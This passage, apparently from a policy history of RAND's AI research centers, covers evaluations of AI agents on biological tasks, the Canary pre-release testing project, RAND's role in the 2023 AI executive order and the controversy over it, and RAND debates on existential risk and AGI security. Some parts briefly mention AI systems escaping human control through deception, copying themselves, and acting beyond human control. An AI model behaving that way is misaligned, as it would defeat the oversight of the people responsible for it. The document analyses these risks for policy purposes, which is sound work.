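- **Choosing a tool.** When the researchers asked directly for a tool with a certain function, many models got about 80 percent of the questions right. All seven did worse when the question was part of a realistic scenario.
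- **Running a tool.** The agents could operate two existing programs for small tasks, but most could not do so every time. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working without supervision.

More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help. On one task, many models appeared to do worse with it, probably because the extra information was unrelated to their mistakes. Experts might therefore struggle to predict which information an agent needs. Models with private weights also refused many of the requests or had them blocked by a filter. As with model A in 2023, a refusal shows how well the safeguards work but not what the model could do without them.

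CAST has also had to replace its tests as models improved. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. The models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real dangers.

These studies do not directly overturn the 2024 result. Mouton and colleagues compared people who had a model with people who did not, whereas the newer studies tested what models could explain or do, without a control group of people working from the internet alone. A controlled comparison is better evidence of added danger, but it is slow and expensive. The 2023 exercise took up to 3,600 hours of the participants' time, before any scoring, and the models were already about half a year old when the final report appeared. Researchers can test agents much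 faster, and Lee and colleagues used language models to grade some of the work after checking these graders on separate sets of answers.

People at RAND still describe the danger differently. In August 2026, a RAND report with Guerra as lead author proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including tiered access to the most sensitive biological data. She said that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed," according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Brent and McKelvey had sounded much more alarmed eight months earlier. Both positions can be right if models give dangerous advice but cannot do most of the work themselves. But officials who read only one of the papers would get very different impressions of the urgency, depending on which one they read.

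### Canary

One-off studies will always lag behind new models. Canary, which RAND runs with METR, is meant to test models before release. Matheny called it RAND's first project to assess frontier systems "while still in development," according to RAND's *Canary*.

METR is a nonprofit that specializes in what AI systems can do without human help. RAND's part of Canary includes research on biological misuse. Canary's funding comes mainly from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, which raised about $38 million for it. METR received about $17 million of that, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), so RAND's share was presumably around $21 million. Lee and colleagues credit Audacious Project donors, so their study was probably part of Canary.

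The partners planned to develop better tests, run them on AI systems and share the results with researchers and governments. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) sets a goal for 2027 that any new AI system should be able to undergo rigorous safety tests before release. By 2024, the partners had evaluated models for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, though it is unclear how much of that work RAND did.

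Canary can make good tests available, but its plan gives it no power to make companies use them. The partners need a developer's cooperation to examine a model before its public release, and a developer with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate.

In his July 2026 interview with RAND, Nevo said models "couldn't really do much" when the evaluation work began. By the time of the interview, he said, they could use cloud labs (laboratories that customers operate remotely) to design and make potentially concerning products without human involvement. He said Canary's tests showed models getting closer to being able to make pathogens on their own. He gave no figures, so his account is weaker evidence than the published studies.

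He thought that improving evaluation methods was perhaps more important than any single result. Canary had helped governments and companies understand how to test open-source models, and had also shown that a test can miss abilities that appear only when a model works as an agent. If he is right about that, some earlier chatbot tests with reassuring results, including RAND's own, may have underestimated what the models could do.

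### AI analysts

CAST's plan to have AI analysts do some of its research resembles work already under way at TASP. Alstott told Schneider in 2025 that TASP was automating parts of its research process.

Some of this was office work, such as sending a document to the right person with the right billing code, and much of it did not need AI. More ambitiously, TASP was exploring the use of a language model to check research drafts for wrong numbers and faulty math, and to read the sources behind a report's claims to see whether they supported them. A model could quickly check 100 citations this way, which might take a person days. Alstott did not expect perfect results from the technology of the time.

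Such a checker would probably have caught the wrong percentage in the 2024 biology study. It would have been less useful for deciding whether four control teams were enough, because that depends on how small an effect the researchers needed to detect.

Alstott's other idea was a "living analysis document." People would choose the data, build the model and write the first version, and an AI system would repeat the analysis a year later with new data. This would suit the electricity table, since its estimates go out of date as companies build power plants and data centers. He hoped it would free his staff to start work in new areas.

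Having an AI system repeat earlier studies would suit research on biological attacks less well. If a system had rerun the 2023 exercise with newer chatbots, it would have kept the original design, in which people typed questions and read the answers, and missed the agents that can run biological software and operate laboratory equipment. Someone at the center had to notice that the research now needed to cover those agents.

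## The 2023 executive order and the dispute over the center's role

In autumn 2023 RAND staff helped the White House with an executive order on AI, which President Biden signed as Executive Order 14110 on October 30. They did this work in private, so the best public guide to what the center wanted is Jeff Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the signing.

### Alstott's six recommendations

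Alstott, TASP's founding director, testified on September 19. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists two other witnesses, Gregory Allen of the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies and Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET, the think tank that Matheny had founded. Alstott said his opinions were his own and not RAND's, though he built on earlier testimony by Matheny.

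Alstott argued that the government should know what a company is doing well before it releases an AI model, because nobody can stop a model from spreading once the whole model is published online. Before the release, the company assembles thousands of advanced chips and then trains the model on them.

Four of his recommendations dealt with these stages. Owners of very large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced chips, would report them to the government, protect them and find out who was using them for huge computations. Developers of the most powerful models would have to guard them against theft. Independent assessors would examine each model before training, during training and before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and an unsafe model could be kept off the market until its developer fixed it. He also wanted a safe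 harbor for companies and agencies to share safety problems with each other, presumably without risking punishment.

Under the other two recommendations, companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, would have to know their customers and check genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences.

Alstott told the senators, without citing a study, that existing AI models could help nonstate groups carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Four months later, RAND published its finding that chatbots had not significantly helped teams plan such attacks. Both statements can be true, because a model can assist an attacker without adding much to what is already on the internet. But the senators could easily have taken his statement to mean more than RAND could show.

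### The reporting duties in section 4

The order (Federal Register, 2023) also covers visas, patents, competition and health care. In Section 4, on safety and security, Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI models. He also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose reporting requirements on AI companies under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents power over industry for national defense.

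The duties applied to any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model." This is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. The company had to keep the government informed about:

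- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done to make the model safer.

The Commerce Department was supposed to define which models companies had to report. Until it did, they had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Alstott had described a model of this size as several times larger than any AI system before it, so the reporting requirement was aimed at models that did not exist yet. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower.

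Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center with fast connections between the machines. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training takes longer, since chips rarely run at their maximum speed.

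Section 4 required companies to send reports, but a developer that reported an alarming test result could still release the model without asking permission.

### Did the order capture all six recommendations?

Senator Ted Cruz later claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. In his letter for the Senate Commerce Committee, he supported this only by inviting the reader, in a footnote, to compare the two documents.

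| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Owners report large clusters, secure them and know who runs very large computations on them | Owners report large clusters. Commerce proposes rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs, but not domestic customers' | Partial |
| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must secure them against theft and leaks | Developers above the same threshold report their security measures, with no minimum standard | Partial |
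| Independent assessors examine models at every stage, and unsafe models can stay off the market | Developers report their own red-team results, and the government gets no power to hold a model back | Slight |
| A safe harbor for sharing safety and security problems | Nothing comparable | None |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA and DNA-making machines must know their customers | A framework encourages sellers to screen customers, and federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it | Partial |
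| Sellers must screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers screening of sequences, but the order sets no length | Partial |

Section 4 of the order touches on five of the six subjects, omitting the safe harbor, and adopts none of Alstott's recommendations in full. Cruz's claim is therefore wrong about the safe harbor and exaggerated about the rest. The order differs most from Alstott's recommendations on independent assessment, the most demanding of them. He wanted outsiders to examine each model, but the order called for companies to describe tests they had run themselves.

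Alstott and the White House chose the same threshold for models, but their thresholds for clusters differ more than they seem to. For 10,000 chips to reach 10²⁰ operations per second, each chip would have to perform 10¹⁶, well beyond the best Nvidia chips of 2023. The order therefore left out many clusters that Alstott wanted the government to know about.

The shared number for models does not show who thought of it first. Alstott may have brought it to the White House, or officials there may have told him they were already considering it.

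### What Politico reported about the drafting

In mid-December 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND had done much more than testify. Politico called RAND's researchers "a driving force" behind the reporting requirements, in a line that the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted. Bordelon relied on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to a summary by Best of AI.

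RAND did help with the order. Days before Biden signed it, Matheny said that RAND had assisted with it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee letter, which cites Politico. He apparently said this at the recorded staff meeting. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday then acknowledged that RAND personnel had played a role in drafting it, according to CryptoRank.

How much of the order RAND staff wrote is less certain. In Cruz's account of the Politico article, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4. Hiday, in the same account, described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. It is unclear which sentences came from RAND, or whether the White House had asked for them. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the order's creation, according to the magazine profile *The Man Behind Biden's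 Sweeping AI Order*.

An AI researcher complained to Politico that RAND had gone beyond a "technical assistance operation" and become an "influence operation," according to Liberty Nation, a conservative news site. The difference depends on who first proposed a policy. If White House officials had already decided that companies should report their biggest training runs and asked Alstott where to set the threshold, he would have been providing technical assistance. If he had suggested the reports to officials who were not considering them, he would have been influencing policy.

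By this test, Hiday's modest description of RAND's work is the more damaging one, because the researcher objected to RAND making the initial recommendations. But "influence operation" is a harsh name for something most think tanks try to do, and Alstott had presented his ideas publicly to the Senate. The complaint is stronger about what RAND did in private and who paid for the staff's time.

The reporting requirements matched the policy priorities of Open Philanthropy, which had given RAND more than $15 million that year, but this is weak evidence that the donor shaped the order. Alstott had worked on the risks of technology in the White House before he came to RAND, so his interest in them did not depend on a grant. The gifts mattered more because they helped build a center where he and others could work on such proposals without a sponsor.

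In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), Bordelon told Schreckinger that the problem was Matheny and Alstott's link to effective altruism, a movement with close ties to the leading AI companies. He did not find it strange that they had gone straight from the White House to an organization that advises it. He thought Open Philanthropy usually attached few conditions to its money beyond the area it wanted people to study. But he said so many groups in Washington had received the money that researchers who doubted the focus on existential risk had become reluctant to say so on the record. This is plausible but hard to check, because the people who could confirm it won't speak publicly.

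### The House Science Committee and NIST

The order gave NIST a great deal to do, and the agency had few resources. It was also setting up the U.S. AI Safety Institute and needed help from outside researchers. On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about how the agency was choosing those researchers. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, names all six, including the Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren.

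Part of their complaint was about procedure. Lucas's spokesperson told Politico that on November 2, three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told committee staff of a plan to give AI safety grants to two outside groups. NIST apparently planned no competition or public notice. It then did not mention the plan at a public session on November 17 or at a briefing for congressional staff on December 11.

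The lawmakers also doubted the quality of the research. They wrote that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and give no evidence for their claims. In a footnote, they listed a recent RAND report on AI and biological risks as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

This was presumably the preliminary paper on RAND's biology exercise. RAND organizes its own reviews, whereas a journal is independent of the researchers it publishes. The lawmakers had a point about this paper in particular, because RAND had publicized it before it could report the exercise's results.

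The letter did not name the two groups. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identifies RAND as one of them, citing two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a large technology company. Lucas's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was one of the groups. RAND did not respond to Politico's questions, and NIST said it was looking at a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made."

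On December 19, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models, according to a Wired story that AIPressRoom reposted. Wired could not establish whether the letter had prompted the request. It is unclear whether RAND ever received a grant. If NIST did plan to give RAND one without competition, RAND would have helped write an order and then been paid to help carry it out, which is a more concrete conflict of interest than anything in the dispute over the drafting.

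### Senator Cruz's letter

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on September 13, 2024, accusing RAND of having had an "outsized role" in drafting the order. He based this accusation mainly on Politico's reporting. He also gave two explanations for RAND's involvement, alleging that it had close ties to AI companies that would benefit and that it had already helped the Biden administration censor Americans online.

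Open Philanthropy did have ties to AI companies, since its main funder was an investor in one of them, Anthropic, but Cruz overstated those ties when he called it "the charitable arm of these AI companies." The order's thresholds were so high that established AI companies were the most likely to have to report and most smaller developers would have been exempt, which counts against Cruz's argument that the order would protect the established companies.

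As evidence of censorship, Cruz cited a 2023 RAND paper about homeland security in the metaverse, which discussed tracking false information there, and two Department of Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation. The paper came from RAND's homeland security division, not from TASP. The contracts show that the department paid RAND to study misinformation, but Cruz gave no example of RAND helping to remove anyone's posts.

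Cruz described section 4 as a plan to control speech. The section's reporting duties mostly concern weapons, software attacks, models that copy themselves, and security against theft, and they set no rules about what a model may say. But one item on the list of tests, the use of software "to influence real or virtual events," is vague enough that an administration could perhaps have read it broadly.

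He asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to list its federal grants and contracts since January 2021 that related to misinformation or AI. He also wanted the names of several groups of people:

- everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised the government about it
- everyone RAND had hired from the federal government since October 30, 2023
- everyone at RAND who had also received pay for their work there from another organization since January 2021, which would probably have included its Horizon fellows.

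Matheny had two weeks, until September 27, to answer. It is unclear whether he did. A full reply would settle much of what remains uncertain about the drafting, including who worked on it.

### The case for RAND's part in the order

RAND told its critics that it had done its normal job. Hiday said RAND exists to study important topics and share its analysis and expertise with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND has advised the government since 1946, and officials are free to ignore its advice. On this view, a White House that wanted rules for AI would have been careless not to consult RAND, and it would have been odd for RAND to refuse because a donor also cared about the subject.

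RAND's history only partly supports this defense, because its traditional advice is documented, starting with the sponsor's contract. If RAND helped the White House informally and paid for the work with gifts, outsiders may have no such record to examine. RAND could have answered much of the criticism by publishing its recommendations after Biden signed the order.

Some people outside the AI risk community also defended RAND or the officials it advised. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, considered effective altruism and the movement for faster AI development equally unhelpful for making policy. But he told VentureBeat in January 2024 that RAND relied on people with different backgrounds and disciplines and was "not set up" to push an ideological agenda. That is a good argument about a report that reviewers from several fields have read, but it is less convincing about text that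 a small team sends directly to the White House.

Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said officials had been working on AI risks long before effective altruists arrived in Washington. He rejected the idea that anyone was duping those officials. In section 4, the White House did not adopt the strictest measures Alstott had proposed in his testimony, which fits Beall's view.

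### Revocation and the Trump administration

In an April 2024 paper that Cruz quoted in his letter, RAND researchers Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra warned that a new president could overturn the order, and they recommended that Congress consider more permanent laws. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of returning to office. According to the U.S. Code, he did so in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which canceled a long list of Biden's actions. That week he also ordered his staff to write an AI action plan within 180 days, as Fortune (2025) reported.

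The center has few documented dealings with the new administration. RAND responded to the White House's request for comments on the action plan, but this does not show that the administration considered its comments. Alstott still had his role at the National Science Foundation in April 2025, after the change of president. In July 2026 Sella Nevo said CAST had given the U.S. government recommendations on secure data centers, though he did not say which agency received them.

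RAND also continued to advise Congress. In March 2025 Jim Mitre, who then led GER, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that artificial general intelligence might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon," according to The Washington Times (2025). His example was a system so good at finding flaws in an enemy's cyberdefenses that it could deliver a crippling first strike. In 2023 Alstott had talked mainly about accidents, theft and terrorists. Mitre's emphasis on military advantage probably appealed more to a Republican Congress, but he was speaking to a committee that oversees the armed forces.

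Press criticism of Matheny resumed in April 2026 with the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which drew on government records about his time in the Biden White House. Matheny had recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, which Open Philanthropy had funded almost entirely, under a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Buchanan then helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged Trump to keep them.

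The records are weaker evidence than these connections suggest. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. The Examiner acknowledged that his and Matheny's ties to CSET did not mean donors had dictated their opinions. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Matheny left the White House before he joined RAND, so the episode is relevant to his network but not to anything TASP did. The Examiner asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but printed none.

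Trump moved partway back toward government review of AI in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and this alarmed officials. Trump then signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for testing new models and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

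The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's. Alstott had also proposed a review of new models in 2023, although he wanted to make it compulsory. CAST is not known to have helped write Trump's order. Officials facing the same problem can arrive at similar measures without getting them from RAND, so the resemblance is a reason for caution about attributing measures in the 2023 order to RAND too.

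## Working alongside RAND's older defense research

RAND's defense researchers had been advising the Pentagon for more than 70 years when a few of their newer colleagues helped the White House with its executive order on AI. Both groups wanted to influence national security policy, but their research questions and funding came from different sources.

| | NSRD and the military FFRDCs | TASP, later CAST |
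|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | The sponsor, whom RAND sometimes persuades to accept a better one | Mostly the center's own managers and researchers |
| Who pays | Mostly government offices, under contract | Donors, for much of the research |
| Time for a study | From answers in real time to long series of war games | From quick advice to about a year for the electricity study |
| Classified work | Much of the war gaming | Probably little, since staff posts don't require a clearance |
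| Seniority | Senior, mid-level and junior researchers on the same projects | A similar mix, plus fellows who may still be undergraduates |
| Success | A government sponsor makes a better decision | A government or a frontier lab acts on the advice |

RAND publishes neither an average study length nor the share of classified work for either group, so those two rows are rough.

### Questions, money and speed

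Many of these differences come from how the work is funded. When a Pentagon office pays NSRD to answer a question and then returns with another, RAND has some evidence that the first answer was useful. Much of CAST's research has no such customer and depends on donors and, to a large extent, on RAND's president, who allocated Open Philanthropy's $6 million gift to TASP. A later president could spend a similar gift on something else, but could not freely choose what to study under the Air Force's contract.

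Who chooses a study's question also affects how well RAND can defend itself. Matheny told Schneider in 2023 that RAND occasionally gets angry letters, and that political pressure was no worse than in earlier decades. He thought this was partly because most of RAND's questions come from civil servants, who may have worked on a problem for 20 years and who stay when the administration changes. That is a good defense of a study the Army ordered, but it is less useful for one RAND chose itself, because a critic can ask why RAND picked the subject.

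The older divisions can also work quickly. In RAND's *A 'Perfect Storm' of Security Risks* (2026), Anu Narayanan, who has run NSRD since February 2026, said current threats put "an enormous premium on speed." Some NSRD researchers work alongside the American special operations command in Europe and a task force against drug cartels. NSRD also leads a quick-reaction team that checks whether spending on critical technology meets the military's needs.

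Alstott's favorite format, a one-page paper for a decision-maker, isn't new at RAND. Brien Alkire, a senior operations researcher who directs a fellows program at Project AIR FORCE, has written 20 one-page papers for the Department of the Air Force as well as more than 60 reports, according to RAND's *Brien Alkire*.

AI policy is so new that few people in it could have a record that long, and someone with about seven years in policy can be a senior figure. Steph Guerra, who heads CAST's work on AI and biotechnology, is a biologist who took a federal job about six months before the COVID-19 pandemic. She later worked at the White House science office and at NIST, where she built up the government's ability to test AI models for national security risks, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

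RAND's early staff were young too. Schneider put their average age in the 1950s at 27 and doubted that the staff were still that young. Matheny replied that most projects need a mix of ages. Senior researchers cost more, so a project usually pays for less of their time.

The two groups also have different audiences. Narayanan hopes NSRD's work helps military and government leaders keep pace with threats. Nevo, CAST's director, counts better security at the frontier labs among his center's achievements. A study for the Army can succeed without any company's agreement, but CAST's advice on protecting AI models has little effect if the companies that own them ignore it. Most of the public evidence that either group has succeeded comes from the people who did the work.

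### War games and the example of the 1950s

Matheny once asked Andrew Marshall, who had worked at RAND before he ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which of RAND's new methods had mattered most. Matheny suggested deterrence theory, game theory and simulation. Marshall chose war games, because they made decisionmakers realize that their assumptions were unrealistic. In a war game, an official has to use her plan against an opponent and see where it fails, rather than just defend it on paper.

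Matheny told Schneider that RAND probably runs more classified war games than any other think tank, and that the results are among the most valuable things it produces. Many of the results are highly classified because the details matter. A CAST resident without a clearance can't see those results, even if a game covers the technology the resident studies.

GER runs its own games. Joel Predd's center has held hundreds of "Day After" simulations on advanced AI for officials, companies and academics, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes another game the center designed, about how national leaders might handle AGI amid economic, military and cultural problems.

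*Infinite Potential* covers seven games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026 using the "Day After" method. In the games, China exploited American anger about AI and lost jobs through a campaign that began with online propaganda and ended with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players, including former federal officials, acted as government policymakers and had two hours to respond. They struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond, and they found serious gaps in coordination between federal and state governments.

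NSRD has also run war games about a long domestic crisis in which American forces were also fighting overseas. Those games raised hard questions about legal authority and how to share scarce resources. The two groups have used the same method on related problems. RAND can publish more about the AI games, presumably because they don't depend on secret war plans, so outsiders can criticize their design. But players who spend two hours imagining a future technology provide weaker evidence than officers who test a plan for weapons they know.

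Matheny claimed continuity with early RAND most clearly in war gaming. He saw the same urgency in the defense researchers working on Taiwan as in the AI and biosecurity staff.

In the interview *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), Matheny described a newer method, decision-making under deep uncertainty, as part of the same tradition. When analysts can't forecast well, they use it to look for policies that work reasonably well in many possible futures, instead of the best policy for the most likely one. For example, nobody knows when AI will reach a given ability, but better safety tests and more secure labs might help whether that takes three years or thirty.

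Matheny also wanted to repeat RAND's success in Soviet studies, where it had almost 100 specialists at the peak. In 2023 RAND had about 30 specialists on China. A shortage of flexible funding was one constraint, because the government paid for a lot of military analysis of China but much less research on how China's bureaucracy makes decisions. GER's China Research Center, which gifts helped to start, therefore adds to the older divisions' work more than it competes with them.

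Matan Chorev, who now runs GER, said the division takes "a lot of inspiration from RAND's founding era," according to RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026). In the late 1940s, RAND's researchers had to plan for nuclear weapons before anyone understood how they would affect world politics. Chorev sees a similar task in AI, but he noted an important difference: governments controlled nuclear technology and do not control AI. RAND's early researchers studied bombers that their main client flew, while CAST has to persuade private companies as well as officials.

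The center resembles early RAND more closely in its funding. Schneider described the Air Force's support for early RAND as something of a blank check, and gifts give the center some of that freedom. But Matheny found in staff memos from the period that many people at RAND felt they were "just turning the crank" on analysis of little relevance. Even in the 1950s, the inventive RAND that he and Chorev admired was probably only part of the organization.

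### The October 2023 staff meeting

At an all-hands meeting in October 2023, shortly before Biden signed the executive order, at least one employee objected to RAND's new direction. Politico obtained a recording of the meeting. Cryptorank's *RAND's Role in Shaping Biden's AI Policy Raises Questions About Influence*, a secondhand account, says the employee worried that RAND's connection with Open Philanthropy might damage its reputation for rigor and objectivity. It also mentions a fear that RAND would put an "effective altruism agenda" ahead of impartial analysis, but it is unclear whether the employee used those words. The account does not include Matheny's answer.

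Cryptorank presents the employee's question as a reaction to the news about RAND's part in the order, but the question came before Politico published its article in December. The employee was already worried about the donor before the press made RAND's role a public controversy.

One recording is poor evidence of what nearly 2,000 people thought, and a staff survey would be much better. Staff who liked the gifts, or who never thought about them, had little reason to speak at the meeting or pass a recording to a reporter. Others may have shared the concern but been reluctant to question the president in public.

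The concern was reasonable, regardless of how many people shared it. Because both groups use RAND's name, a researcher who studies Army logistics could lose projects if sponsors began to doubt RAND's independence, yet would gain little from gifts for AI research. RAND's rules against donor influence cover its findings but don't protect its reputation.

### The disagreement over existential risk

In March 2024, RAND published *Is AI an Existential Risk?*, a panel discussion among five of its own researchers. Two said no, two said yes, and one was unsure.

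Jeff Alstott, then TASP's director, answered "Yes." He had already said that the return of smallpox kept him up at night. In his view, a group no longer needs much special equipment to start a pandemic, so the main barrier is knowledge, which AI could supply. He also feared that AI systems would eventually do harm on their own.

Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies ethics, technology and security, said yes for a different reason. He worried about slow damage to institutions and to people's ability to lead meaningful lives, which could happen without superintelligence. He defined an existential risk as an unrecoverable harm to humanity's potential, so a catastrophe could be existential even if everyone survived it.

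Jonathan Welburn, a senior researcher, shared some of these worries. His worst case was a society in which the owners of new technology held all the wealth and made all the decisions. He differed from Boudreaux mainly in thinking that humanity could recover, even if the harm lasted for generations.

Nidhi Kalra, a senior information scientist, also said no. She called AI "gas on the fire" and was more concerned about the fires, such as climate change, nuclear war and inequality. She also argued that humans had proved resilient over millions of years, which is a weak argument about a danger that no earlier generation faced. Her point about existing dangers is more useful because, if AI mainly makes them worse, reducing the danger of nuclear war might protect people better than a rule about AI models.

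Edward Geist, a nuclear strategist, was unsure whether future AI is an existential risk. He said that today's nuclear arsenals probably could not kill everyone, although a country could build one that might. Most people would still call the hydrogen bomb an existential risk. If a weapon that scientists have studied for decades is this hard to judge, a confident answer about future AI is premature.

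Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Alstott and Boudreaux gave the same answer but feared different events, and the event Boudreaux feared would not meet Geist's narrower definition, human extinction. Kalra suggested a "very RAND-like" approach to making policy despite the disagreement. Analysts would ask what they would have to believe to prefer one action to another, how much evidence the choice requires, and what would follow if they were wrong. With this approach, an official could decide whether to require safety tests without first deciding whether AI could end humanity.

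Geist wanted RAND to play the kind of role in AI policy that it had played in reducing the danger of thermonuclear war. He thought some of the methods from that period might be adapted to AI.

RAND chose the panelists, perhaps to show a range of views, so the even split does not show what the whole staff believed. It also does not show a divide between GER and the rest of RAND. According to RAND, Kalra was running one of GER's centers by July 2026, so the division's leadership included someone who had publicly rejected the idea that AI was an existential risk.

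The disagreement continued when Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible concerns to him than "AI doom." According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, his research found that AI could possibly cause human extinction, but only with extreme difficulty. AI was unlikely to do so through nuclear war or climate change, and a pandemic was a bigger threat. The pandemic finding gives Alstott's concern about smallpox some support. Vermeer, who doubted the most extreme danger, had also formally reviewed the center's study of model weights, its best-known work on security.

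### Five hard problems

Jim Mitre used the methods of a defense strategist on the center's subject. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine that an AI company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans, at the touch of a button. The testimony drew on a paper with the same title that he and Predd, an engineer, had published that February. Their five problems were:

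- **Wonder weapons.** AI suddenly gives one country a decisive advantage, such as a missile defense that cancels out a rival's nuclear weapons.
- **Systemic shifts in power.** AI changes the military or economic balance between countries without any single decisive weapon.
- **Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction.** AI helps people without training to build, for example, a biological weapon.
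- **Artificial entities with agency.** AI systems act on their own in ways that people can't control.
- **Instability.** The race for AGI, or fear of losing it, makes war more likely.

A RAND strategist of the 1950s would have recognized three of the problems on Mitre and Predd's list: surprise weapons, shifts in the balance of power and unstable arms races. TASP and the Meselson Center were already studying another, the danger from nonexperts, and loss of control over AI is a central concern of the AI risk community. Because the list included all of these, neither defense strategists nor AI specialists could treat their own problem as the only one.

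In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre said he thought technologists were "a little out of their depth" on national security, while many people in national security did not know where the technology might go. He said a crash program like the Manhattan Project might keep the United States ahead but might also push China into a race. A moratorium might prevent a loss of control but let China or another country get ahead.

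The list is useful for finding weaknesses in a plan but less useful for choosing one, because it doesn't show how much danger of one kind is worth accepting to reduce another. Mitre said he did not know how AI would develop over the next five years, which makes that judgment very hard. He advised the government to follow the technology closely and let its cyber operators experiment with the best models.

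Other RAND researchers built on the list in *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025), which considers what each problem would encourage the United States and China to do. They expected a mix of competition and cooperation on wonder weapons, shifts in power and instability, and also saw a danger of conflict over wonder weapons. They saw reasons only for cooperation on nonexperts and uncontrolled AI, since both countries would suffer. They suggested that cooperation could start from a 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

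In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller drew on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back has less reason to strike first, and its enemy has less to gain from attacking. Frelinger and Mueller wanted the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. They did not offer a way to win the race to AGI or slow it down. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller warned against assuming that the first country to reach AGI will inevitably dominate the world.

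In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) returned to game theory, which strategists had used in the early nuclear era. He began with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Suppose, using invented figures, that each gains 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both sabotage each other. If only one sabotages the other, it gets 4 points and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 point instead of 3. Root found that wonder weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike made such a rivalry worse.

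He then added dangers that threaten both countries, such as the loss of control over AI. Suppose that any sabotage now takes another 4 points from each side. A country that expects cooperation gets 3 points for cooperating and none for sabotaging, so it does better by cooperating. If it expects sabotage, it still loses less by sabotaging too. Cooperation becomes possible, but the two countries need some reason to trust each other.

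Such results depend heavily on the payoffs the researcher chooses. They also leave out Marshall's point, which he considered important, that governments don't always behave like single rational players. Matheny's example was the Soviet biological weapons program, whose laboratories developed pathogens that made no strategic sense, partly because the work brought them prestige and attracted good scientists. An AI program could expand for similar reasons.

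### People who connect the two groups

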